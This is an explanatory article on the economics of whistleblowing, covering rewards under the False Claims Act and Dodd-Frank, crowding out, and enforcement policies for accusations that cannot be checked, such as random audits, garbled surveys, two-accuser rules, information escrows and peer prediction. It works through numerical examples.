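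Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* lists four other appeals courts that have upheld the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions. A sixth court, the Third Circuit, heard the same arguments in March 2026 in Janssen's appeal against the $1.6 billion verdict. On 13 November the Fifth Circuit, one of the four, allowed the government to end a whistleblower's suit about the trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The government's power to end such suits helps the Act's defenders because it puts private plaintiffs under some official control. Willett wrote the court's opinion. He also wrote a separate opinion doubting that the Act is constitutional, according to the blog post *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (A Plebe's Site, 2026).

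If the Supreme Court struck down the provisions, the government could still sue contractors itself and Congress could still pay for tips, but a whistleblower could no longer continue alone with a case the government declined. The Janssen verdict came from such a case, as National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026) notes, but large wins of this kind are unusual. According to Casey and Niblett's figures, plaintiffs win about 5 per cent of the cases that the government doesn't join.

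### More reports, and better ones

Recoveries on this scale do not show what rewards achieve, because some of these whistleblowers would have reported without a reward. To find a comparison group, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than either the SEC or the companies' auditors.

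The government pays many of the bills in health care, unlike in most industries, so an employee who discovers a fraud there can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees elsewhere usually could not claim a comparable reward in those years. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries.

The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns employees' share of exposed frauds, not the chance that an employee reports one. Suppose employees in an ordinary industry expose 14 frauds and everyone else exposes 86. The employees' share rises to 41 per cent if they expose 60 and the others still expose 86. It rises just as much if employees still expose 14 but the others expose only 20, and fewer frauds come to light. Health care also differs in ways besides rewards. For example, its staff may have stronger professional norms or see more of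 the records that prove a fraud. Few of the 216 cases came from health care, so the researchers could not examine these differences closely.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by studying federal appeals court rulings that increased whistleblowers' financial incentive to file False Claims Act suits. Each ruling bound only the courts in one region, so the researchers could compare suits there with suits elsewhere. When the incentive grew, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the suits and settled a larger share.

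If larger rewards mainly attracted people with rumours, these shares should have fallen. Suppose 30 of 100 suits settle, and a larger reward brings in 20 more suits. If the share that settles rises to 32 per cent, about 38 of the 120 suits settle. Unless the larger reward also improved the original 100, about 8 of the 20 new suits settle. That is 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of the original suits, so the new suits are stronger on average.

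Settlement is an imperfect measure of whether a claim is true, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs. The department may also investigate longer because it has more suits to handle. But it has little reason to join a worthless case, so the rise in the share it joined is better evidence. The finding may not extend to programmes that pay for tips. Casey and Niblett argue that the cost of a lawsuit discourages people with weak information, and an SEC tip costs much less.

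Whistleblowers may also raise s, the chance that a violation they report leads to a sanction. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues found that penalties were higher and prison sentences longer in cases with a whistleblower, and that regulators began proceedings sooner. The whistleblowers may not have caused these differences, since people may be more likely to report serious frauds. The study also covers only cases that ended in enforcement, so it can't show how many tips led to no enforcement action.

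*Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews common objections to American reward programmes and finds little evidence that the programmes had led to a large number of malicious reports or stopped employees from raising concerns inside their companies. These programmes pay only when a report leads to the recovery of money, so their record is a poor guide to a programme that pays for accusations nobody can check.

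### Fewer violations

Leder-Luis studied deterrence in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, using Medicare payment records. He selected successful whistleblower suits that each concerned a particular kind of billing and tracked spending on it before and after the suit. He compared this spending with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other kinds of care whose spending had followed a similar path before the suit. He estimated deterrence as the gap between actual spending and the control after the suit.

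The suits he examined produced settlements of about $1.9 billion. He estimates that they also saved Medicare about $18.9 billion, roughly ten times as much, by changing how providers billed. Counting only the settlements would therefore miss most of the benefit.

The ratio probably doesn't hold for whistleblower suits in general. Leder-Luis studied large, successful cases, and a small or failed suit gives other providers less reason to change. Other events may also explain part of the fall in spending. One case involved hospitals that inflated their charges to collect the extra payments Medicare makes for unusually expensive patients. Medicare rewrote its rules for those payments in 2003, which would have reduced spending even without a lawsuit. Lower spending also doesn't always mean less fraud, because nervous doctors may stop providing care their patients need.

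A simple comparison of accounting fraud before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 would also reflect the aftermath of the financial crisis. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, instead compared companies over the same years. Some states have their own false claims acts, which let a whistleblower sue when the state loses money. A state loses money if its pension fund owns shares in a company whose accounts turn out to be false. Employees of companies whose shares were owned by pension funds in these states therefore already had a possible reward before 2010, while employees of other companies gained one only with Dodd-Frank.

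Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Dyck and colleagues later estimated that about 10 per cent of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year. At that rate, the reduction would mean one or two fewer fraudulent companies in every hundred.

Pension funds don't choose shares at random, so the two groups may have recovered differently from the crisis. Dodd-Frank also applied to both groups, so if it deterred some fraud at companies already exposed to state laws, the comparison understates its full effect. Researchers can't observe fraud directly, so all studies of this kind rely on exposed cases or on warning signs in the accounts. Rewards change how many frauds come to light, which distorts counts of exposed cases, and aggressive but lawful accounting can produce the same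 warning signs as fraud.

### When money discourages witnesses

Field studies can't easily separate people who report for money from people who report because they think it is right. Payment may also weaken the moral motive, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. If this effect is strong enough, offering a reward reduces the number of reports.

In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) described workplace misconduct to more than 2,000 employees in the United States and varied the law that applied to it. Some respondents read about a reward, and others about protection from retaliation, a duty to report or a fine for silence. When respondents did not consider the misconduct very serious, the size of the reward strongly affected whether they expected to report it. When they found it morally offensive, a reward added little and could even reduce reporting. The choices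 were hypothetical, however, and people may overstate what they would do without a reward.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a laboratory experiment with real money. Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break a rule to benefit the firm at the public's expense, and an employee could report it. The researchers varied whether the employee received a reward and whether members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the employee's decision.

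In one experiment, rewards substantially increased reporting and did little to weaken the effect of social approval. The prospect of being judged increased reporting when the public could see the harm a violation caused, but reduced it when the public was less aware of the harm. This suggests that rewards are most useful for violations whose harm is hard to see, where a whistleblower can expect less gratitude. The sums were small and the participants were strangers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would act if they had to accuse a longtime colleague.

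In the field experiment *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2023) invited employees of Afghanistan's Ministry of Education to report confidentially on each other's absences. He offered half of them money for reporting an absence. He also told some employees about the penalties that absent colleagues might face, and promised others that he would not pass their reports to the government.

| What employees believed about their reports | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
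|---|---|---|
| A colleague might face a penalty | 15% | 10% |
| The government would not see the report | 6% | 12% |

The reward doubled reporting when a report could not hurt anyone, but cut it by a third when a colleague might suffer. The employees therefore did want the money, and Fiorin concludes that people object to being paid for harming others. Feldman and Lobel also found that a reward could reduce reporting, but for a different reason. Their respondents were most easily put off when the misconduct itself seemed very wrong. Butler and colleagues may have found little crowding out because their whistleblowers protected members of the public from harm. The harm from a colleague's absence is harder to see, although the neglected pupils or offices do suffer.

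Absence from work is also a minor violation compared with the frauds behind most SEC awards, and a multimillion-dollar award may overcome scruples that a small payment doesn't. But an enforcer that relies on small rewards should take the result seriously. In the running example, 40 per cent of witnesses report without pay, and a reward of 3.75 persuades enough of the others to reach the 62.5 per cent needed for deterrence. Suppose that offering any reward silences a third of the unpaid reporters, and that no amount of money brings them back. The unpaid reporters who remain make up about 27 per cent of witnesses, and the reward must rise to almost 6 to reach the same threshold. If the offer silenced all the unpaid reporters, only 60 per cent of witnesses would be left, too few for deterrence however much the enforcer paid.

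*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) presents experimental evidence that a reward programme with a minimum, such as the SEC's $1 million threshold, can discourage people from reporting frauds too small to qualify. The reward may lead people to treat reporting as a financial decision, so that they see no reason to report when they would receive nothing. An enforcer could avoid this by also paying a modest fixed sum for smaller cases, although Fiorin's results suggest that a modest sum also has risks.

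### When witnesses can lie

*Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants had a reason to make false reports. Whistleblowers received job protection instead of money, and unproductive employees had good reason to expect dismissal. One set of rules protected any employee who claimed to believe that the employer had broken the law, while a stricter set required evidence. A prosecutor then decided whether to investigate.

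The easier form of protection produced more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors investigated less readily because of the false reports, which weakened deterrence. The stricter form reduced both problems.

Unlike the protection in the earlier discussion of rewards, this kind also benefits liars, who keep their jobs while the case is open. In the running example, a false report costs its author 0.2. If it also saves a job worth 1 to someone about to lose it, the liar gains 0.8 before receiving any reward. At a reward of 8, the penalty for a rejected report must then be at least

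$$L = \frac{0.1 \times 8 + 0.8}{0.9} \approx 1.78,$$

whereas a penalty of 1 was enough before. A reward that depends on the enforcer upholding the report is safer in this respect, because most liars never receive it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily people lie, since participants knew they were playing a game and an unfounded accusation harmed nobody outside the game. The experiment also made the false report an obvious way to avoid dismissal.

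### Violations that no study observes

None of this evidence shows how rewards affect violations that nobody witnesses. In laboratory experiments, researchers tell the potential whistleblower what happened, so every violation has a witness (w = 1). Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that had already come to light, and Dey and colleagues studied lawsuits that witnesses had filed. Leder-Luis could observe providers who were never sued, but only for kinds of billing that a whistleblower had already exposed.

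Violators can respond to rewards by hiding what they do. Suppose that 60 of 100 frauds have a witness and that a reward raises the reporting rate from 0.4 to 0.7. In response, ten of the violators who had a witness stop committing fraud, and another ten switch to a kind that nobody can see. There are now 40 frauds with a witness and 50 without.

| What a researcher counts | Before the reward | After the reward | Change |
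|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that witnesses report | 24 | 28 | +17% |
| Frauds that have a witness | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| All frauds | 100 | 90 | −10% |

A study of reported cases would find an increase, and a study of frauds known to witnesses would find a fall more than three times as large as the true fall. Berger and Lee's approach could in principle capture the overall change, but only if their measure of fraud detects well-hidden frauds as readily as others.

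*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2021) compares lawsuits with prior approval, a control that doesn't depend on testimony. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on non-emergency ambulance rides to and from dialysis clinics, and prosecutors and whistleblowers alleged that many of the patients did not need an ambulance. In some states, Medicare began to require approval before it would keep paying for a patient's rides. This reduced spending much more than criminal and civil suits did on their own. The driver and the patient usually know whether an ambulance is necessary, but they have little reason to report a violation because the patient gets a free ride and the driver gets paid. The approval requirement meant that Medicare no longer had to wait for either of them to complain.

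## Accusations that cannot be checked

The American programmes reward reports that lead to a recovery, but a clerk who heard her superior demand a bribe in a closed room has no evidence but her word. How the enforcer chooses to respond to her accusation still affects both whether she speaks and whether her superior takes bribes.

### Why a threat can cost nothing

Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this problem with one official, one witness and an enforcer. Suppose the official can take bribes worth g = 10, and one clerk knows whether he does. The enforcer can't check what she says, but it can send a team to take over the office for a while. The team's visit costs a corrupt official 40 and an honest one nothing. Events then run in this order:

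1. The enforcer announces how likely it is to send the team if the clerk accuses the official (chance α) and if she denies that he takes bribes (chance β).
2. The official decides whether to take bribes and tells the clerk how badly he will hurt her if the team comes.
3. The clerk accuses him or denies the bribes.
4. The team comes or stays away. The official sees only this, not what the clerk said, and carries out his threat if it comes.

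The clerk values the result of the team's visit at 4 if she has truthfully accused the official, and at 0 if she has covered for him. The official loses 10 for each unit of harm he does to the clerk, because he has to find a pretext and may draw attention to himself.

The obvious policy, sending the team after every accusation and never otherwise (α = 1, β = 0), fails because the official only has to threaten the clerk with slightly more harm than 4. Accusing him would then leave her worse off, so she denies the bribes, the team stays away, and he keeps the full 10 without having to carry out the threat. Raising the cost of a visit from 40 to 400 would change nothing, since no visit takes place.

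The official loses less by threatening the clerk than by bribing her, because he has to pay a bribe whenever she stays silent but has to carry out a threat only if she reports him. The threat works only if she believes him, though. Hurting her once the team has arrived would only leave him worse off, so threats work best for officials known to be vindictive.

### Acting without an accusation

Now suppose the team sometimes comes even though the clerk denied the bribes. The official can't tell a random visit from one that she caused, so he has to punish her after both if his threat is to mean anything. Silence no longer keeps her safe. If he threatens harm of h, accusing him is worth α(4 − h) to her and covering for him is worth −βh, so she accuses him if

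$$h \le \frac{4\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

To silence her, he must threaten a little more than this. If she then stays silent, taking bribes costs him β(40 + 10h) on average, because each random visit costs him 40 plus the cost of the retaliation. If he makes no threat, she accuses him and he expects to lose 40α. He chooses the option that costs less, and takes bribes if that cost is below 10.

| Chance of a visit after an accusation (α) | Chance after a denial (β) | Threat needed for silence | Cost of bribes if the clerk is silent | Cost if she accuses him | Result |
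|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 40 | Bribes, no accusation |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 40 | Bribes, no accusation |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 12 | 8 | Bribes and an accusation |
| 1 | 0.118 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 40 | No bribes |
| 0.25 | 0.096 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 10 | No bribes |

The last two policies both stop the bribes, but the final one needs fewer visits to honest offices. If the enforcer ignores three accusations in four, a denial does less to protect the clerk from a visit, so the official has to threaten her with a heavier punishment. The enforcer can then use a lower β. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that under the best policy in their basic model, the enforcer always ignores some accusations and makes some visits without an accusation.

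Every official is honest under such a policy, so with 1,000 offices, the enforcer makes 96 visits and finds nothing wrong. An enforcer who chose offices at random without asking anyone would need 250 visits, because a corrupt official loses 40 when visited and the expected loss must reach 10. Asking the clerk therefore saves 154 visits, even though nobody can check her answer and she never has anything to report.

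The weak point is that a manager who sees visit after visit find nothing will be tempted to stop making them. Once β falls to zero, whoever makes the threat again has nothing to lose by it. The enforcer therefore needs some way to commit to the visits in advance, such as a published lottery.

Visits may also hurt honest officials, and then more visits can lead them to take bribes. Suppose an honest official loses 8 from a visit, with α = 0.28 and β = 0.14. He loses 1.12 on average if he is honest, and 11.2 if he takes bribes and the clerk accuses him. The difference is just above 10, so he stays honest. If the enforcer raises β to 0.2, his average loss from honesty rises to 1.6, the difference falls to 9.6, and he starts taking bribes.

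Random visits also protect malicious witnesses. A clerk who wants to hurt an honest superior can accuse him and, if he suspects her, say the visit was chosen by lottery. Malicious accusations may therefore increase along with sincere ones.

### What unchecked reports can measure

A lack of complaints is hard to interpret when witnesses may be under threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention eBay, where one study found that 99.1 per cent of the feedback traders left each other was positive. They attribute this largely to fear of retaliation. In the table above, the enforcer hears no accusations under four of the five policies, and officials take bribes under two of those four.

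An enforcer cannot tell how common violations are from the number of complaints alone, even when that number is large. If 30 per cent of clerks accuse their superiors, all the accusers could be lying, or all the other clerks could be covering for guilty superiors. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if the enforcer observes complaints under only one policy and knows nothing about the motives of the people involved, the complaints are consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

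If the clerk's answer differs under two policies with the same ratio α/β, the official must be behaving differently. What she says about a given official depends on this ratio and not on how often the team comes. Doubling both chances doubles what she can expect from accusing him and from covering for him, so her choice doesn't change, and neither does his choice between silencing her and letting her talk.

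Suppose the enforcer randomly assigns offices to one of two policies. Under the first, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and clerks in 30 per cent of offices accuse their superior. Under the second, α = 0.3 and β = 0.15, and clerks in 18 per cent of offices do so. More frequent visits at the same ratio can only make officials more honest, so at least 12 per cent of officials would take bribes under the first policy but stay honest under the second. So at least 12 per cent are corrupt under the first policy, and at most 88 per cent are corrupt under the second. These limits hold even if some clerks are malicious.

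They are also rather wide because they assume so little. But an enforcer who let the ratio change could be badly misled. In the earlier example, moving from α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 to α = 1 and β = 0.05 would eliminate accusations even though every official would still be taking bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise lowering the ratio until witnesses start to complain, then raising both chances together.

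### Random complaints in garment factories

An enforcer can also add the randomness to the record of complaints, so that nobody knows which ones are real. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, senior managers wanted to know how much supervisors were harassing workers. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisor.

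J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes how researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes", a method the researchers call hard garbling. If a supervisor learned that a worker's record contained a complaint, the worker could truthfully say that the computer might have put it there. The researchers also tried building rapport with workers and leaving out the question that identified their team.

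| Behaviour reported | Direct question | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |

The rates with garbling exclude the complaints that the computer added. The researchers can remove these from the total because they know how often the computer changes an answer. If it changes a share k of the "no" answers, and a share y of the records show a complaint, the share x of workers who really complained is

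$$x = \frac{y-k}{1-k}.$$

With k = 0.2, for example, a true rate of 5.9 per cent would produce complaints in about 24.7 per cent of the records. Fewer than one in four recorded complaints would be real, so a worker punished for a single record would usually have said nothing.

This kind of privacy makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 respondents and the same k, the standard error of the 5.9 per cent estimate would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for direct questions answered honestly. But workers did not answer direct questions honestly. They reported only about a quarter as much physical harassment when asked directly, so the direct estimate would be more precise but much too low.

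Nobody checked the complaints, and garbling protects malicious workers too, so the extra complaints could in principle be false. Reports rose most for physical and sexual harassment, presumably the most dangerous to report, and much less for threats. Someone with a grudge could have used any of the three questions, so this pattern is some evidence against false reporting.

The other two treatments did not raise reporting overall. Boudreau and colleagues point out that leaving out team identities also hides where the harassment happens, so an enforcer who does so loses useful information for little gain. They also found that harassment was not confined to a few managers, and that victims were often isolated within their teams. An isolated victim has nobody to confirm her account, and many enforcers won't act without confirmation.

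### Two accusers and a cautious offender

Asking for a second accuser seems a natural way to deal with reports that nobody can check. *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024) uses the latest version of the model of crime and testimony introduced at the start to analyse how this affects offenders and witnesses.

Suppose a supervisor can demand a secret payment from each of two workers, and gains 10 each time. A worker he has approached accuses him with probability 0.5. A worker he hasn't approached accuses him with probability 0.1, out of spite. The judge fines him 250, but only if both workers accuse him.

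| Workers he approaches | Chance that both accuse him | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.5 |
| One | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 62.5 |

Approaching one worker adds 10 to a supervisor's expected fine, which equals his gain, so some supervisors approach nobody and some approach one worker. None approaches both, because approaching the second worker would add another 50. At a fine of 40, approaching both would add only 9.6 for a gain of 20, so a supervisor would do it. The two-accuser rule therefore prevents repeated violations when it is combined with a heavy fine.

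It also damages the testimony. A worker whom the supervisor approached can infer that he didn't approach her colleague, so she expects her colleague to support her with probability 0.1. If half of all supervisors approach one worker, chosen at random, then a worker who was left alone thinks there is a one in three chance that he approached her colleague. She therefore expects support with probability 0.1 + 0.4/3, or about 0.23. This means a liar, whom the supervisor left alone, is more than twice as likely to find support as an honest witness, whom he approached.

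Support matters because retaliation is worse if the supervisor escapes a fine. Suppose an accuser loses 1 if he escapes and nothing if the judge fines him. If the chance of a fine is p, she accuses him only if seeing him fined is worth at least (1 − p)/p to her. That threshold is 9 for the honest witness (p = 0.1) and about 3.3 for the liar (p ≈ 0.23). Suppose also that a fine is worth 10 more to a worker he approached. She will then accuse him even if she likes him by up to 1 on the same scale, while a worker he left alone needs a grudge of at least 3.3. The gap between them is 4.3, but it would be 10 if both expected support with probability 0.1. The smaller gap makes an accusation weaker evidence of what the supervisor did.

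Two accusations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Both workers accuse the supervisor with probability 0.05 if he approached one of them and 0.01 if he approached neither, so two accusations multiply the odds of guilt by 5. A single accusation multiplies the odds that he approached that particular worker by the same factor (0.5/0.1). A cautious offender approaches only one worker, so the other accuser always saw nothing and her accusation adds no evidence. If he had approached both workers, two accusations would be 25 times as likely as if he had approached neither.

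### Why heavier punishment makes it worse

Suppose the legislature doubles the fine to 500. If nothing else changed, approaching one worker would now add 20 to the expected fine, and no supervisor would approach anyone. But a judge who knew this would treat every accusation as false and never impose the fine, so supervisors would start again. In the only stable outcome, accusations sometimes lead to a fine, but so rarely that some supervisors still find a violation worthwhile.

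If the judge now fines only half of those whom both workers accuse, the honest witness's chance of success falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the liar's from about 0.23 to 0.12. The honest witness now accuses the supervisor only if seeing him fined is worth at least 19 to her, and the liar only if it is worth at least about 7.6. Having been approached adds 10 to that value for the honest witness, but she still needs a grudge of 9, more than the liar's 7.6. Accusations would then count in the supervisor's favour, which can't be a stable outcome either.

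The two kinds of worker must therefore behave more alike. If a worker's chance of accusing the supervisor hardly depends on whether he approached her, knowing that he left her colleague alone hardly changes her expectation of support, and the honest witness is no longer at a disadvantage. But accusations then carry almost no information. Pei and Strulovici show that as the fine grows relative to the gain from a violation, a guilty supervisor's chance of conviction comes arbitrarily close to an innocent one's.

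Violations become more common as a result. Suppose the judge requires 5 to 1 odds of guilt, or a probability of about 83 per cent. In equilibrium, two accusations must bring the odds to exactly that point. If they multiply the odds by 5, the odds before the accusations must be even, so half of all supervisors commit a violation.

| How much two accusations multiply the odds of guilt | Share of supervisors who commit a violation |
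|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 1.25 | 80% |
| Almost 1 | 83% |

The deterrence condition omits this effect because it treats the chance of a sanction as fixed. Adding witnesses doesn't solve the problem. Pei and Strulovici prove that with three or more witnesses and a large enough punishment, the judge convicts only if every witness accuses the defendant. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the reports collectively become less informative as the number of witnesses grows.

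The result depends on offenders weighing a small gain against a large punishment and stopping in time. Pei and Strulovici also allow for some supervisors who would never break the rule and others who may commit several violations, and under a heavy punishment the two witnesses' observations are still negatively correlated. But if an offender is driven by compulsion and keeps going whatever the risk, his victims do have reason to expect each other's support.

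### Changing the rule or the punishment

In an early draft, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) proposed a milder punishment as one remedy. With a smaller fine, a judge can act on a single accusation without deterring every supervisor, so accusations remain believable. Suppose an accusation from either worker is enough for a fine. With the same chances of accusation, the supervisor's chance of a fine is 0.19 if he approaches nobody, 0.55 if he approaches one worker and 0.75 if he approaches both. At a fine of 35, approaching one worker adds 12.6 to his expected fine and gains him 10, while approaching both adds 19.6 and gains him 20, so he approaches both or neither.

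A worker he has approached can now count on a colleague with the same story, so honest witnesses become more willing to speak than liars. Pei and Strulovici find that fewer people offend under intermediate punishments of this kind, but those who do may offend more than once. An enforcer who most wants to prevent repeated abuse might reasonably prefer the heavier punishment. Innocent people in the example also face a high risk of being fined, at 19 per cent.

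The judge could instead keep the heavy fine and assess each allegation separately. Suppose a defendant faces two independent allegations, each 80 per cent likely to be true. The chance that at least one is true is 96 per cent. If the standard of proof is 90 per cent, a judge who combines the allegations convicts him, but one who assesses them separately doesn't. Separate assessment seems to let an obviously guilty person go, and some legal scholars have argued for combining allegations.

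But separate assessment changes what offenders do. In Pei and Strulovici's model, it means that each accusation raises the chance of conviction by the same amount. If one accusation leads to the fine of 250 with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.2, each worker the supervisor approaches adds 0.4 × 0.1 × 250 = 10 to his expected fine, whether or not he approaches the other, so he has no reason to stop at one. A worker he approaches therefore learns nothing about her colleague, and honest witnesses no longer expect less support than liars.

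Pei and Strulovici compare the two rules when the punishment is very large and the enforcer limits the share of convictions that are wrongful. The result depends on an index R, which is higher when fewer people hold grudges strong enough to make them lie. The table shows the lowest achievable number of violations per supervisor, out of a possible two, calculated with their formula.

| Index of truthfulness (R) | One conviction in five may be wrongful | One in ten may be wrongful |
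|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 (both must accuse) | 0.90 (both must accuse) |
| 5 | 0.65 (each accusation counts) | 0.90 (both must accuse) |
| 10 | 0.45 (each accusation counts) | 0.71 (each accusation counts) |

Letting each accusation count is better when few people lie and the enforcer can tolerate some mistakes. When lies are common or mistakes are intolerable, requiring both accusers works best. The testimony is then nearly worthless, but the rule at least stops anyone from offending twice. None of the figures is close to zero, so testimony that nobody can check leaves much crime undeterred, however heavy the punishment.

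Separate assessment is also harder in practice than in the model. In mock trials, jurors convict more often on a charge when they hear it together with others. *Evaluating the joinder effect among multiple complainants in criminal court* (2026) notes that the law often requires courts to evaluate each complainant independently, but that psychological research on context gives reason to doubt they do so when complainants testify in the same trial. A workplace could come closer to separate assessment by having different people judge different complaints.

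A third option is to reward the lone accuser. In the example, an accuser loses 1 when the supervisor escapes. If the enforcer pays her 1 whenever no colleague supports her, she no longer needs to guess what her colleague will do. She accuses him if seeing him fined is worth anything to her. The honest witness then speaks unless she likes the supervisor by more than 10, the liar speaks only if she has a grudge against him, and the gap between them returns to its full size.

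The payment has to match the loss closely. If the payment is 1.5, a worker who saw nothing and bears no grudge would gain by inventing a story that nobody else will confirm. People also differ in what they lose, and a liar who is about to leave the company may lose almost nothing. Restoring an honest witness's job or lost wages is safer than a cash payment because it is worth little to someone who suffered no retaliation, though it still gives some help to a liar who did suffer it.

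### Why true accusers wait

Lee and Suen make the opposite assumption, that offenders tend to repeat what they did. In their model of sexual misconduct, true victims and false accusers have the same to gain and lose, but a true victim has reason to think there are other victims, while a false accuser has less reason to expect support. True victims are therefore more willing to come forward, and the public can rationally give their accusations some credit.

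Suppose an accuser gains 5 if another accuser comes forward and loses 4 if none does. A victim who puts the chance of another accuser at 0.5 expects to gain 0.5 by speaking first. A liar who puts it at 0.1 expects to lose 3.1 and keeps quiet. But a victim who puts it at 0.4 expects to lose 0.4, so she waits. If somebody else speaks, she can then accuse too and gain 5, and her earlier silence is not evidence for or against her account.

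Once someone has made a first accusation, however, liars can come forward too. Late accusations are therefore a mixture of true ones from victims who were waiting for someone else to speak and false ones from liars who saw an opportunity. Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to give late accusations less weight. This is hard on the victims who waited, because they were telling the truth and had held back for lack of support.

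The case of Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach eventually accused of more than a hundred incidents of child abuse, shows the harm that waiting can do. Lee and Suen recount that the first report, in 2008, was not believed, and that the state attorney general told the accuser the authorities needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky. They arrested him only after a witness made a second report in 2010.

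Sandusky was plainly not the cautious offender who stops at one victim. Pei and Strulovici note that Lee and Suen take the probability of an offence as given, while the offender in their own model chooses how many to commit after considering how the judge will respond. This difference explains the disagreement over whether a victim should expect there to be others. One victim is a sign of more if offenders act on impulse or believe that nobody will ever speak, but a sign of no more if they keep track of how many people could accuse them. An enforcer may face both kinds of offender, and requiring corroboration works much better against the first.

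### Holding an accusation until another arrives

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows in 2012 to spare victims the risk of speaking first. A victim deposits an accusation with a third party, who keeps it sealed until somebody else accuses the same person. If nobody does, the accused never learns of it.

In the last example, an unsupported deposit brings no loss, so the victim who puts the chance of another accuser at 0.4 now expects to gain 0.4 × 5 = 2 and no longer waits. The date on her deposit also shows that she wrote it before anyone else had spoken publicly, which removes much of the suspicion that late accusations attract.

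A liar also loses nothing by depositing a false accusation. An innocent person's protection is that two people must lie about him before the escrow opens. If 20 people could accuse him and each has a 2 per cent chance of making a false deposit, the chance of at least one false deposit is 33 per cent, but the chance of two or more is only 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that liars act independently, but two friends who agree on a story can open the escrow whenever they like.

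The escrow works best against people with many victims. The next table assumes that each victim makes a deposit with probability 0.4.

| Victims | Chance of at least one deposit | Chance that the escrow opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |

An escrow works like a two-accuser rule, except that it protects lone accusers from retaliation. A cautious offender can still avoid exposure by stopping at one victim, because the escrow then opens only if someone adds a false accusation to the true one. Isolated victims like those in the Bangladeshi factories would wait indefinitely, and the violation might continue in the meantime.

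The online platform Callisto has used a multiple-accuser approach for reports of sexual assault on American campuses. In a remark that Pei and Strulovici quote from the *New York Times*, Keith Hiatt, who directed a human rights technology programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that it might reinforce the belief that women need corroboration to be believed. Callisto's use shows that an escrow can operate, but not how many of its accusations would otherwise have gone unreported. Researchers would need to compare similar campuses with and without Callisto to find out.

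The number of accusations required need not be fixed. Huey (2024) studies a firm that decides whether to dismiss a manager based on reports about him. If reporting is costly, some thresholds make truthful reporting impossible, and a single fixed threshold can be worse for the firm than asking nobody. Mixing two thresholds generally does better.

An escrow could adopt the same idea by passing on a lone deposit one time in four. An offender with a single victim would then face a 10 per cent chance that her accusation reaches the enforcer, instead of none. The victim would have to accept some risk of being the only accuser, and would need protection if that happened.

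## Paying witnesses for agreement

A second witness can help the enforcer decide how much to pay for a report, just as a second accuser helps determine when an escrow releases one. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare each person's report with someone else's on the same matter, so the enforcer never has to find out who was right. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed the method for product reviews, academic refereeing and similar judgements.

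To apply it to violations, the enforcer asks at least two people about the same case, and each answers "violation" or "no violation". The witnesses might be two workers on the same shift, or two moderators paid to review the same post. In the examples below, each witness looks at the case separately and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there was a violation.

### Why paying for a match fails

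The simplest rule pays each witness 1 if their answers match. Suppose half of all cases are violations. Two honest witnesses match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each earns 0.68 on average. But if both always answer "no violation", they match every time and earn 1 without looking at the case. Neither can gain by changing their answer alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and their answers give the enforcer no information.

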